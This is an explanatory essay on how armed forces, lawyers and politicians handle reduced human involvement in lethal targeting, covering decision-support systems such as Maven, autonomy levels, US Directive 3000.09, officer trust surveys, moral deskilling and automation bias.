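# Preparing military lawyers, commanders and politicians for limited human involvement in lethal force

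## What limited human involvement means, and who has to agree to it

Limited human involvement in lethal force means that software, or the weapon itself, does part of the work of choosing and hitting a target. People still order the attack and answer for it, but they make fewer of the choices involved, have less time to make them, or make them well before anyone fires. The practice is older than the current debate about it. Military staffs have used computerised decision aids since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the very different military systems given that label. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars on its own, dates from the early 1990s.

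Three groups have to agree before a state fights with limited human involvement. Military lawyers advise whether an attack would be lawful, commanders order it, and politicians set the policy and limits within which commanders act. What they agree to depends on which part of an attack the machine has taken over.

### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a brigade suspects that its enemy keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Somebody had to notice the warehouse first. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages provide far more information than analysts can look through, and software now does much of the sifting. Wood and colleagues describe vision models that pick out vehicles and buildings in imagery, and language-processing models that search text for people, places and intentions. Palantir, an American data company, claims that its MetaConstellation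 platform can merge such feeds and alert users whenever a condition they have set is met, such as lorries being at the warehouse after midnight.

Staff must then identify the target by establishing what the building holds, who works there and who lives beside it. Software can gather the sightings, attach a label ("probable munitions store") and rank the warehouse against other candidates. It is less useful for checking whether the label is right, because the analyst may have only the data the software used to produce it. Reliable figures on how well such software performs can also be hard to find. Clearview AI offered Ukraine a facial-recognition system based on billions of images from the internet, and Wood and colleagues judge its overall reliability unclear.

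Planners choose a weapon and a time, and estimate how many civilians the blast might kill. Computer models help with the estimate, but the result depends on what someone has entered about the people in the neighbouring houses. The file goes to a lawyer for advice and then to the officer who can approve the strike. Vendors advertise language models that can draft the briefings both of them read. Where an armed force uses software only for decision support, the lawyer still gives the advice and the officer still decides whether to approve the strike, but by then much of what they know about the target warehouse has reached them through a machine.

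After a crew fires, the weapon may steer itself over the last stretch. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small armed drone that circles until it has a target, could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis from July 2026. The last step is damage assessment. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but it is easier to see a hole in a roof this way than to tell who was under it.

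Striking the warehouse is deliberate targeting, because planners know in advance that the target exists and where it is. If a rocket launcher drives out of the gate, the brigade turns to dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets of opportunity, and has to run through the same steps in minutes. Automation saves the most time in dynamic targeting, when staff have the least chance to check it.

The United States military joins these steps together mainly with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to sort through drone video with computer vision. Maven puts sensor feeds, detections and lists of possible targets on shared screens, so staff can pass a target from desk to desk until someone approves or drops it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne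 Corps could match the output of a targeting cell of about two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the comparison holds, each person handles about a hundred times as much, but it does not measure how often either cell was wrong.

### Who makes the last choice

Maven is a decision-support system. It makes proposals that a person must approve before anyone is killed, so that person can stop a wrong one. An autonomous weapon system does not need this approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines such a system as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets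 that an operator has selected.

Academics and campaigners more often speak of a loop. A system with a human in the loop acts only if a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* uses a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The three vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

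| Level | Division of work | Loop term | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds the target, picks it and attacks | In the loop | Semi-autonomous at most |
| 2 | Software offers several targets; a person picks one | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| 3 | Software picks a target; a person has to approve it | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| 4 | Software picks and attacks; a supervisor can stop it | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
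| 5 | Software picks and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

A weapon's place in the table depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop and says they can recognise and track targets by themselves. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each engagement. Just Security concludes that what could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. The difference lies in settings and standing procedures, which a commander or a ministry can change without buying new equipment.

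Outsiders also have difficulty telling which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputed. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. Ukrainian air-defence commanders reasonably inferred from this that nobody had been guiding the drone, but someone may have given it a particular target before launch.

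### How involvement shrinks

The most obvious way to reduce human involvement is to ask people for fewer decisions. Moving from level 3 to level 4 does this openly, because a supervisor with a veto need not decide anything, and so does giving one operator a whole team of drones. Filtering does it less visibly. If software scans 400 buildings and shows the staff 30, nobody has made a decision about the other 370, and if one of them was the real rocket store, nobody may know.

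A lack of time can also limit human involvement, even when people still make every decision. Homeland Security News Wire repeats a claim by US Central Command that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Staffs work in parallel and can prepare target lists in advance, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target. Haste alone also does not mean a loss of control. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) hold that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even with only seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, using nothing but sensor and computer data. But the pilot has trained for that situation and faces a narrow question about one aircraft, while an officer approving strikes in a town has to think about who is in the houses.

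The third change concerns when people decide, and how specifically. A commander may approve a class of target, an area and a period, and leave the weapon to find the individual targets. The Dutch government has argued for this "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly agree. They accept that people have made the targeting decision when planners know that a target exists and have mapped it, and that a lighter check before firing may then be enough. They think the argument fails for targets of opportunity, especially among civilians, because there was no particular target to judge at the planning stage.

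American policy is similarly unclear about what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and excludes a general type such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the group. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original group is responsible if the swarm then hits something unlawful.

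### What lawyers, commanders and politicians each decide

The lawyer's advice is based on a few rules of the law of armed conflict that apply whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the first group. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or calling off the strike. For the warehouse, a lawyer would ask what evidence there is that rockets are inside, how many people next door are likely to die, and whether the brigade could wait until they have left. Lawyers also take part in weapons reviews, which examine a new weapon before anyone uses it.

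Lawyers advise, but commanders choose the targets, weigh the expected advantage against the expected harm, and give the order or delegate that power through rules of engagement. Directive 3000.09 adds duties for the most senior commanders, the heads of the American combatant commands. They must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in keeping with each weapon's design, testing, approval and operator training. They must also get approval before changing a weapon that was exempt from senior review into one that requires it. A commander who agrees to use an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon is therefore accepting, largely on trust, that other people tested it under conditions like the ones at hand.

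Politicians set the policy, decide which powers to delegate and how far down, and set limits, such as which kinds of weapon forces may field. They seldom review individual targets. In the United States, much of this work falls to political appointees at the Pentagon. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a panel of the same make-up must approve it again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the requirement if there is an urgent military need.

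The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by attacking materiel (equipment rather than people). It covers only weapon systems, so a stand-alone program that proposes targets can fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly every proposed target. The boundary between weapon and planning software is debatable. Horowitz and Scharre count the targeting process as part of the weapon system, while Just Security finds it unclear where software that plans and carries out multi-step operations would fall.

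### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Two competing phrases describe how much human involvement lethal force requires. One, "meaningful human control," comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in 2013 to demand human control over individual attacks. It was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the next year, and many states warmed to it, partly because it was loose enough for governments with different aims to endorse.

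Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, define meaningful human control by three conditions. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful, and design, testing and training must make their control effective. These conditions don't require a person to pick each target. Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two views of what the phrase adds to the law. On the modest view, it adds no rule and only guides designers and users towards weapons with which people can obey the existing rules. On the maximalist view, human control is a separate legal requirement, so a weapon able to satisfy distinction and proportionality would still be illegal without it. Maximalists therefore have to identify a harm that existing law misses. They usually cite a malfunction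 for which nobody is accountable, a moral judgement made by something that is not a moral agent, or a weapon that behaves lawfully until it fails and then attacks many wrong targets at once.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in a study published under the name of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose a stricter limit. They argue that people should keep to levels 1 and 2 by default, and that states should have to agree on any exceptions. They say level 4 could be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome do. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control in any setting.

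The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It first appeared in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and remained in the January 2023 reissue, which an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, called "a clarification, not a major change". The directive requires the Department to design weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. A separate clause requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Neither clause requires a human to approve every engagement, and the directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, since the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, complained that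 the reissue had missed the chance to clear up the ambiguity.

The two phrases have much the same implications for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They differ for weapons such as a loitering drone that a commander sends to search ten square kilometres for rocket launchers for two hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it. Directive 3000.09 could allow it if the senior officials had approved it, the tests supported it, and the drone broke off or asked for instructions when it could not keep within the limits the commander intended. On Horowitz and Scharre's three components, it might even count as being under meaningful control, provided the commander knew enough about the area. The choice of wording therefore settles less than the campaigns over it suggest. The underlying disagreement is whether a commander who chooses an area and a class of targets has decided on an attack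 or has only permitted a machine to decide on one.

Just Security interprets current Pentagon policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon and knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. The policy does not ban such weapons and sets out a process for approving them. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings, so officers planning the same strike may have to meet different standards.

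The American wording may soon change. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). The deadline passed in September, and no new text appears to have become public by early October. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved to write the phrase into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes it, a defence secretary could no longer drop the standard by reissuing a directive, though officials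 would still have to work out what "appropriate" requires.

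## Acceptance: whether reluctance is a problem to be trained away

Officers can agree to use a weapon without believing that it works. Acceptance is an institution's or official's agreement to let people use a system. Trust is a person's expectation that the system will perform as it should, and trustworthiness is whether it would do so in the conditions at hand. For example, a commander might send a loitering drone to search ten square kilometres for rocket launchers. Her ministry may have accepted the drone because the enemy has one too. She may distrust it because she has never seen it fly through jamming. The drone may be good at finding launchers but poor at telling them from lorries loaded with pipes. A course that made her more comfortable with the drone would not make it less likely to hit a lorry.

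The philosopher Adam Henschke draws this distinction in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Paul Lushenko and Rob Sparrow. In his view, the attitudes of different generations don't settle whether a system deserves more trust than people give it, or far less. He adds that the word "trust" sounds like praise. On one philosophical account, trust is an unquestioning attitude, which few people would want in an officer approving a strike.

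### Officers who support what they do not trust

Lushenko (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents evidence that acceptance and trust do not always go together among American officers. Lushenko, then an Army lieutenant colonel on the War College's faculty, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The American military draws its future generals and admirals from officers like these.

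Each officer read one of five scenarios, chosen at random. Four described AI working at either the tactical or the strategic level, overseen by either a person or a machine. The fifth left those details out and served as a baseline. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

Officers' trust fell most, to 18.8 per cent below the baseline, when AI made strategic decisions without human oversight. When a person oversaw the strategic AI, trust fell by 10.5 per cent. Support for the unsupervised strategic AI fell by almost as much. But officers supported what Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, in which a machine directs people in combat, significantly more than they trusted it. They also supported it more than any of the other three arrangements.

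Lushenko calls the gap a misalignment and suspects that officers feel obliged to embrace it, since the Army and Navy are building their plans around this kind of fighting. He goes further in the podcast, saying that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust because the top brass keep telling them the technology is decisive.

A less worrying explanation is that support is a judgement about policy while trust is a prediction about performance, so a person can support a system without trusting it. A general can sensibly approve an unreliable radio jammer if the alternative is no jammer, and officers may support tactical AI because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Lushenko found a gap in the opposite direction when he surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes, as some considered a strike legitimate but gave it less support.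 Either way, approval is poor evidence that the person who gave it thinks the system works. A lawyer who relies on a commander's approval, or a minister who relies on a general's, could wrongly assume that the officer trusts the system.

### The argument for reducing reluctance

In a January 2024 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko warns that equipment can fall short because its users don't trust it, for example when they take too long to approve targets. He has also described users so sceptical that they keep interrupting a system until it loses its intended advantage. If a brigade's air defence works only when its crew lets it fire, a crew that hesitates may get people killed.

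The case for using training to overcome this reluctance has four steps:

1. War will outpace people who decide on each attack case by case.
2. The tools perform at least as well as people in the conditions of use.
3. Officers' reluctance comes from habit and culture, not from how the tools perform.
4. Training should therefore reduce the reluctance.

The conclusion depends on all the earlier steps. If the tools are worse than people, using them to act faster only produces mistakes faster. If officers are reluctant because the tools are unreliable, the tools need to be improved.

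### Whether war will outpace human decisions

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, criticise the American doctrine of "humans with AI", which holds that people and machines do better together because each has abilities the other lacks. They argue that the quality of a decision depends on the setting as well as on who makes it, and that fast, automated warfare is a terrible setting for people to make decisions in.

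Hill and Gerras's title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and end up hiding the unwrapped ones in their clothes. Officers with a growing queue of targets would be in a similar position. Colleagues they might ask for help would be just as busy, and military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect them to improvise.

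One way to shorten the queue is to approve recommendations in bundles. If an officer approves fifty at once, the system is in practice human-on-the-loop, although everyone can still call it human-in-the-loop. Another way is to approve whatever the machine proposes. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, the software Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers might also change the settings without permission, so that the software shows them less information or handles more cases alone. Each of these shortcuts can cause trouble elsewhere, because other parts of the system depend on the officer's decisions.

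The two professors conclude that military AI capable of making lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They support this with psychology and analogy, not measurements of officers at work. The argument is most convincing when the enemy sets the pace, as with a salvo of missiles approaching a ship, and less convincing for lists of targets. Another Lavender user they quote said "the targets never end", with 36,000 more waiting. Software on the officers' own side, not the enemy, had created that queue, and their superiors could have chosen to work through it more slowly.

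Paul Scharre, who wrote with Horowitz on meaningful human control, takes such a speed-up seriously but does not think armed forces should welcome it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a tipping point after which combat moves too fast for people to respond. He says no one has a good answer to how people would then control escalation or end the war. A force that had trained its officers to accept this pace might win more engagements and still be unable to stop fighting when its government wanted it to.

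Hill and Gerras's argument also supports acceptance training less than it first appears to. They predict that overloaded officers will defer too much, which is the opposite of reluctance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, expects the same of anyone asked to approve a thousand recommendations in a day. If these predictions are right, teaching people to be more accepting would make the problem worse. The pace of war may be a good reason to redesign the work, or to automate particular tasks openly, but it does not show that officers are too cautious.

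### Whether the tools do as well as people

The best figures in favour of the tools come from Ukraine. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the figures measure only whether a drone hits what it was aimed at, so an accurate strike on the wrong lorry still counts as a hit.

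Some writers go further and present automation as a duty. T. X. Hammes of the US National Defense University argues that armed forces ought to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only for decision support. That would depend on what its designers set it to prioritise and how well it could recognise the people at risk.

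How good a tool looks also depends on what people would have done without it. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, points out that drones compare well with saturation bombing, but may not if the alternative was to leave a target near civilians alone. Suppose software finds the suspected rocket store on the edge of town, which the brigade would otherwise never have noticed, and the brigade strikes it. Even if the weapon performs perfectly, more civilians may die than if nobody had used the software. Whether the strike was worthwhile depends on the rockets, which a figure for strike accuracy leaves out.

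The enemy will also try to make the tool fail. Lushenko quotes a former Air Force colonel working as an analyst for the Joint Staff, who says operators find it difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary. An accurate test result from a quiet range may be out of date a month later.

Doubts about AI go out of date too. In 2023 the Pentagon claimed that advances in data and AI let leaders make "better decisions faster". *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, called that claim optimistic. It dates from when the Pentagon was first investigating large language models. Much more capable models have since replaced those, so anyone making the same complaint today would need to test the current ones.

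There is good evidence that tools match people at some narrow tasks, such as steering a drone through the last stretch of its flight, but much less that they match people at deciding whether a building is a military objective or a man is a fighter. Even a tool that outperforms people by itself may not improve the performance of the staff who use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone.

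### Whether reluctance comes from culture

Armed forces do have habits that could make officers suspicious of machines. Lushenko notes that services tend to be conservative about equipment, especially when it threatens the missions around which they have built their identities. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found what looks like such a habit in a 2017 study of the American troops who call in air strikes. These troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, which the researchers called the "warm fuzzy" problem. Drone operators disputed the findings. The preference may come from sentiment or from a belief that a pilot overhead will do better in an emergency, and it is difficult to tell which by asking people what aircraft they like.

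The British evidence was even more limited. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review for King's College London, found that trust in autonomous systems was underdeveloped among the armed forces and that researchers had barely studied it. The review drew mostly on policy papers and other material from outside academic journals, so it could not establish why soldiers were wary. It recommended long-term engagement to close "trust gaps", a phrase that makes low trust sound like a defect in the soldiers, but it also quoted a senior US Navy commander's warning against trusting the machines too much.

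Lushenko's 2026 article is a better test because he varied the systems and measured how trust changed. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows which features of a thing drive people's opinions of it. The researcher shows officers invented systems with randomly combined features and asks them to rate each one, rather than asking them what they care about. A precise system might cause many casualties in one scenario and few in the next. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare the average rating of the precise systems with that of the less precise ones and attribute the difference to precision.

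Lushenko ran the experiment at the two war colleges in October 2023. Nearly a hundred officers each rated nine scenarios, which gave him more than 800 ratings. Every scenario involved a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The scenarios varied in nine respects:

- the platform (ground, air or space);
- its purpose;
- its precision;
- its degree of autonomy;
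- the number of civilian casualties;
- the number of American soldiers saved;
- its contribution to the mission;
- who regulated it;
- which other country had adopted it.

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The effects in the table are differences between average ratings. For example, trust averaged 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision, so the effect of precision was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale.

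| What changed in the scenario | Average trust after the change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | 0.70 | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Highest civilian toll instead of 0–2 casualties | 0.47 | −0.31 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | 0.67 | +0.05 |
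| International regulation instead of none | 0.67 | +0.09 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, lowering trust by about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale. Officers marked down any system that killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it helped the mission. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. Neither the platform nor which other country used the technology made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia. Lushenko emphasises the officers' preference for international regulation, but American regulation did almost as well, with an average of 0.66.

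These results count against the idea that reluctance is mainly habit, because officers changed their ratings according to what the system did, whom it hurt and who was checking it. An officer who disliked machines on principle would have little reason to trust a precise one more than an imprecise one. The officers weren't especially hostile either. Their average trust in fully autonomous systems was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, falling below it only for the highest civilian toll. But in the five-scenario experiment, Lushenko described officers as generally distrustful. How reluctant officers appear therefore depends partly on how much a researcher tells them about the system.

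One result could partly reflect culture. Full autonomy lowered a system's rating by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between moderate and maximum precision. The scenarios stated each system's precision and the casualties it caused, so performance on those measures can't explain the drop. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which is the attitude that supporters of acceptance training want to change. Another wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", a concern about responsibility that a better sensor would only partly address. Other officers may have doubted that an autonomous system would perform as well as the scenario claimed. The ratings do not show how much of the 0.09 comes from each of these views.

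The experiment has other limits. The officers were a convenience sample and did not represent the American military, or even the Army and Navy. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes Army technology in a war, and he accepts that other researchers may want to test strategic decisions separately. The officers answered without the sleeplessness and anxiety of a real crisis, and more than two years before the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used AI decision-support systems. Their ratings also show only what they say about a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) instead tested West Point cadets for automation bias and algorithm aversion.

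Cadets help test the cultural explanation because they have had less time to absorb the habits of the service. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

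This fits equally well with the theory that long service makes people suspicious of new machines and the theory that it teaches them the consequences of misidentifying a target. Making colonels think more like cadets might raise their trust by making them more tolerant of errors, which is not a good reason to do it.

In their 2024 study, *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow found that cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in strategic decisions, and did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast, Lushenko says the research suggests that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. If he is right, training can raise trust, but we can't tell from the cadets' opinions whether the machines would deserve it.

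Sparrow is wary of deferring to people who have grown up with digital technology. They may have learned that their elders' fears were silly, or they may have become so used to the technology that they no longer notice what they have lost because of it. He says that being used to something does not mean understanding it. Culture can therefore produce acceptance as easily as reluctance. Lushenko adds that people sometimes trust a machine because they see others trusting it, and that this pressure is probably strong in an organisation whose leaders set the norms. By his account, the officers who supported minotaur warfare without trusting it had been under that kind of pressure.

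Reluctance can have little to do with habit. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert to be false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes his doubts to his knowledge that the system was new and untested. Training him to accept its alerts would have removed the only check that worked, though one case can't show that doubters are usually right.

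### Whether training should reduce it

Lushenko wants officers to learn about AI throughout their careers, from officer training to the war colleges, but his results suggest that this may not make them more accepting of it. In the five-scenario experiment, officers with more education trusted AI less, and he takes this to mean that greater knowledge raises questions about its merits and limits. This is a correlation, so education may not be the cause. If it is, a good course could make officers more reluctant, and an armed force that judged the course by how much it increased trust would consider it a failure.

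His other recommendations mostly concern the systems and the rules around them. He asks for more testing, clearer doctrine about where and why units should use AI, and an explanation of how American policy relates to international law. He expects trust to rise if leaders act on what officers say they care about. Unlike acceptance training, this approach leaves the officers' standards unchanged and requires the armed forces to meet them.

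If training aims only to build trust, that trust may not last. Lushenko cites research showing that people who start with high trust in AI tend to lose it once the system makes mistakes. Krause describes a similar danger with the most capable weapons. A machine that makes its own combat decisions needs little from its operators, which can build trust while it works. But one catastrophic malfunction could destroy that trust among the soldiers who fight beside it. Krause also accepts that a commander can waste a capable system by giving it too little freedom.

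Sparrow and Henschke would rather train people to ask questions. Sparrow's example is the airline industry, which he says has taught crews to consider that their instruments might be wrong and kept up the skills they need to check. He says telling officers to check a target before they fire is useless if they never practise without the software. Henschke compares this to training in the law of armed conflict, which has taught soldiers when to question an order without making them question every one. An officer trained this way might accept a company's system for guiding missiles but refuse its software for identifying fighters, which a survey of general attitudes would probably record as mixed feelings.

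### Moral deskilling

Some critics think reluctance is worth protecting even when the machine performs well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the best-known version of this argument in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which warned of the "moral deskilling" of the military. She argued that moral judgement is a skill people develop through practice, by facing real choices and living with the results. If machines make those choices, people get less practice, and their ability to judge weakens or never develops.

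Suppose a young captain spends her first years in targeting confirming the labels that software has put on buildings. The labels are nearly always right, so she rarely has to think about them. Fifteen years later, as a colonel, she has to judge whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the families living under it. Her work with the software has given her no practice in making that kind of judgment. If she also supervises the software, her lack of practice weakens the safeguard meant to catch its errors.

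There is good reason to expect this with practical skills. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* describes how soldiers get worse at navigating, observing and making decisions under uncertainty when they train for long periods with technology that does these things for them. The loss often shows only under stress, when they need the skills most.

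Lushenko saw a related problem at the US Army War College, where instructors split a class into three groups for a planning exercise. One group worked without AI, one used it to check for anything they had missed, and one used it from the start to write the policy. After comparing their experiences, the groups concluded that people need expertise to recognise when the AI's answer is nonsense. Lushenko argues that officers should learn to plan without AI before they use it. The exercise produced seminar feedback about planning rather than a measured comparison. Evidence that moral judgement decays in the same way is much harder to find, so Vallor's argument still rests largely on the analogy with other skills.

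Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is concerned with how automated killing affects the people who carry it out. She and Neil Renic argued in 2023 that the technologies behind it "erode moral constraints". Lushenko thinks the results of his conjoint survey contradict them. The officers he surveyed cared a great deal about civilian casualties and seemed to expect some American losses, about 20 soldiers by his reckoning, in return for protecting civilians. But he asked experienced officers about imaginary systems, and Renic and Schwarz's claim is about what happens to people who use such systems. Testing it would require following users over time.

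Hill and Gerras, who disagree with Schwarz about automation, mention a finding that gives Schwarz some support. In research by Shane Schweitzer and others, decision-makers judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when they heard that an algorithm had selected the applicants. Hiring is very different from approving a strike, but if the effect carries over to targeting, the reviewing officer would give people less consideration because a machine had put them on the list.

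*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by the US defence institute DKI APCSS, makes a case for reluctance, addressed to commanders. It argues that leaders must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience. Following the political theorist Michael Walzer, it holds that even a justified decision to harm people leaves a "moral remainder", a burden that the decision-maker must carry. It does not call for a ban on military AI. An officer could meet its demand while using Maven all day, provided she still regarded the deaths as the result of her own decisions.

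### When people decide badly

The obvious reply to all these arguments for protecting human judgement is that human judgement in war is often terrible. Krause acknowledges that tired soldiers overlook things and become negligent, and that others act abusively, take revenge and commit war crimes. Krause adds that for each worry about autonomous systems, someone can point to a comparable problem with purely human decisions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that a robot could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it has no need to protect itself, and that it would not act out of revenge for a dead friend.

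This is a serious objection to Vallor, because losing a skill matters less if people were never very good at it. The objection is strongest at a checkpoint, where a nineteen-year-old has two seconds to decide whether an approaching car is carrying a bomb. It is weaker in a headquarters, where the officers choosing targets are usually in no immediate danger and errors are more likely to come from bad information. A machine working from the same information can repeat those errors across an entire target list.

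A machine without anger also carries out whatever policy its users give it. If commanders set a low standard of proof for calling someone a fighter, the software will apply it to everyone it examines. Sparrow points out that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving family why their son is dead. The people who chose the standard will have to do that, and they can be as frightened or vengeful as any soldier at a checkpoint.

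## Reliance: when people follow machine advice and when they reject it

Reliance is how officers act when they have to accept or reject a machine's proposal, and it can differ a good deal from the attitudes to machines that Lushenko's surveys recorded. An officer who tells a researcher that she will never trust AI may still approve forty of its proposals in a morning, because she has no time to check them and nothing to check them against.

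### Two opposite mistakes

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is in the current conditions. Suppose a program labels vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time in open desert and 70 per cent of the time in towns. If most of the test pictures came from the desert, its makers could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy overall. An officer who assumed 90 per cent accuracy everywhere would check labels too often in the desert and not often enough in towns.

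Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bakery that the machine has labelled a "probable munitions store". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an air-defence crew ignores a faint engine noise because the screen is empty. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

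Reducing one of these tendencies does not necessarily reduce the other. Suppose a tool proposes 100 targets, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and four officers each review the list.

| How the officer decides | Wrong proposals approved (out of 10) | Right proposals rejected (out of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 |
| Approves nine in ten at random | 9 | 9 |
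| Recognises most of the wrong ones | 2 | 5 |

A course that only made officers more suspicious would move them from the first row towards the second. They would approve fewer wrong targets, and a ministry that measured only wrong approvals would judge the course a success. The officer in the third row approves the same share of proposals as the tool gets right, but she doesn't distinguish right proposals from wrong ones, so she catches one error in ten. The numbers in both columns can fall together only if officers get better at recognising which proposals are wrong, perhaps because they have a second source or know where the tool tends to fail.

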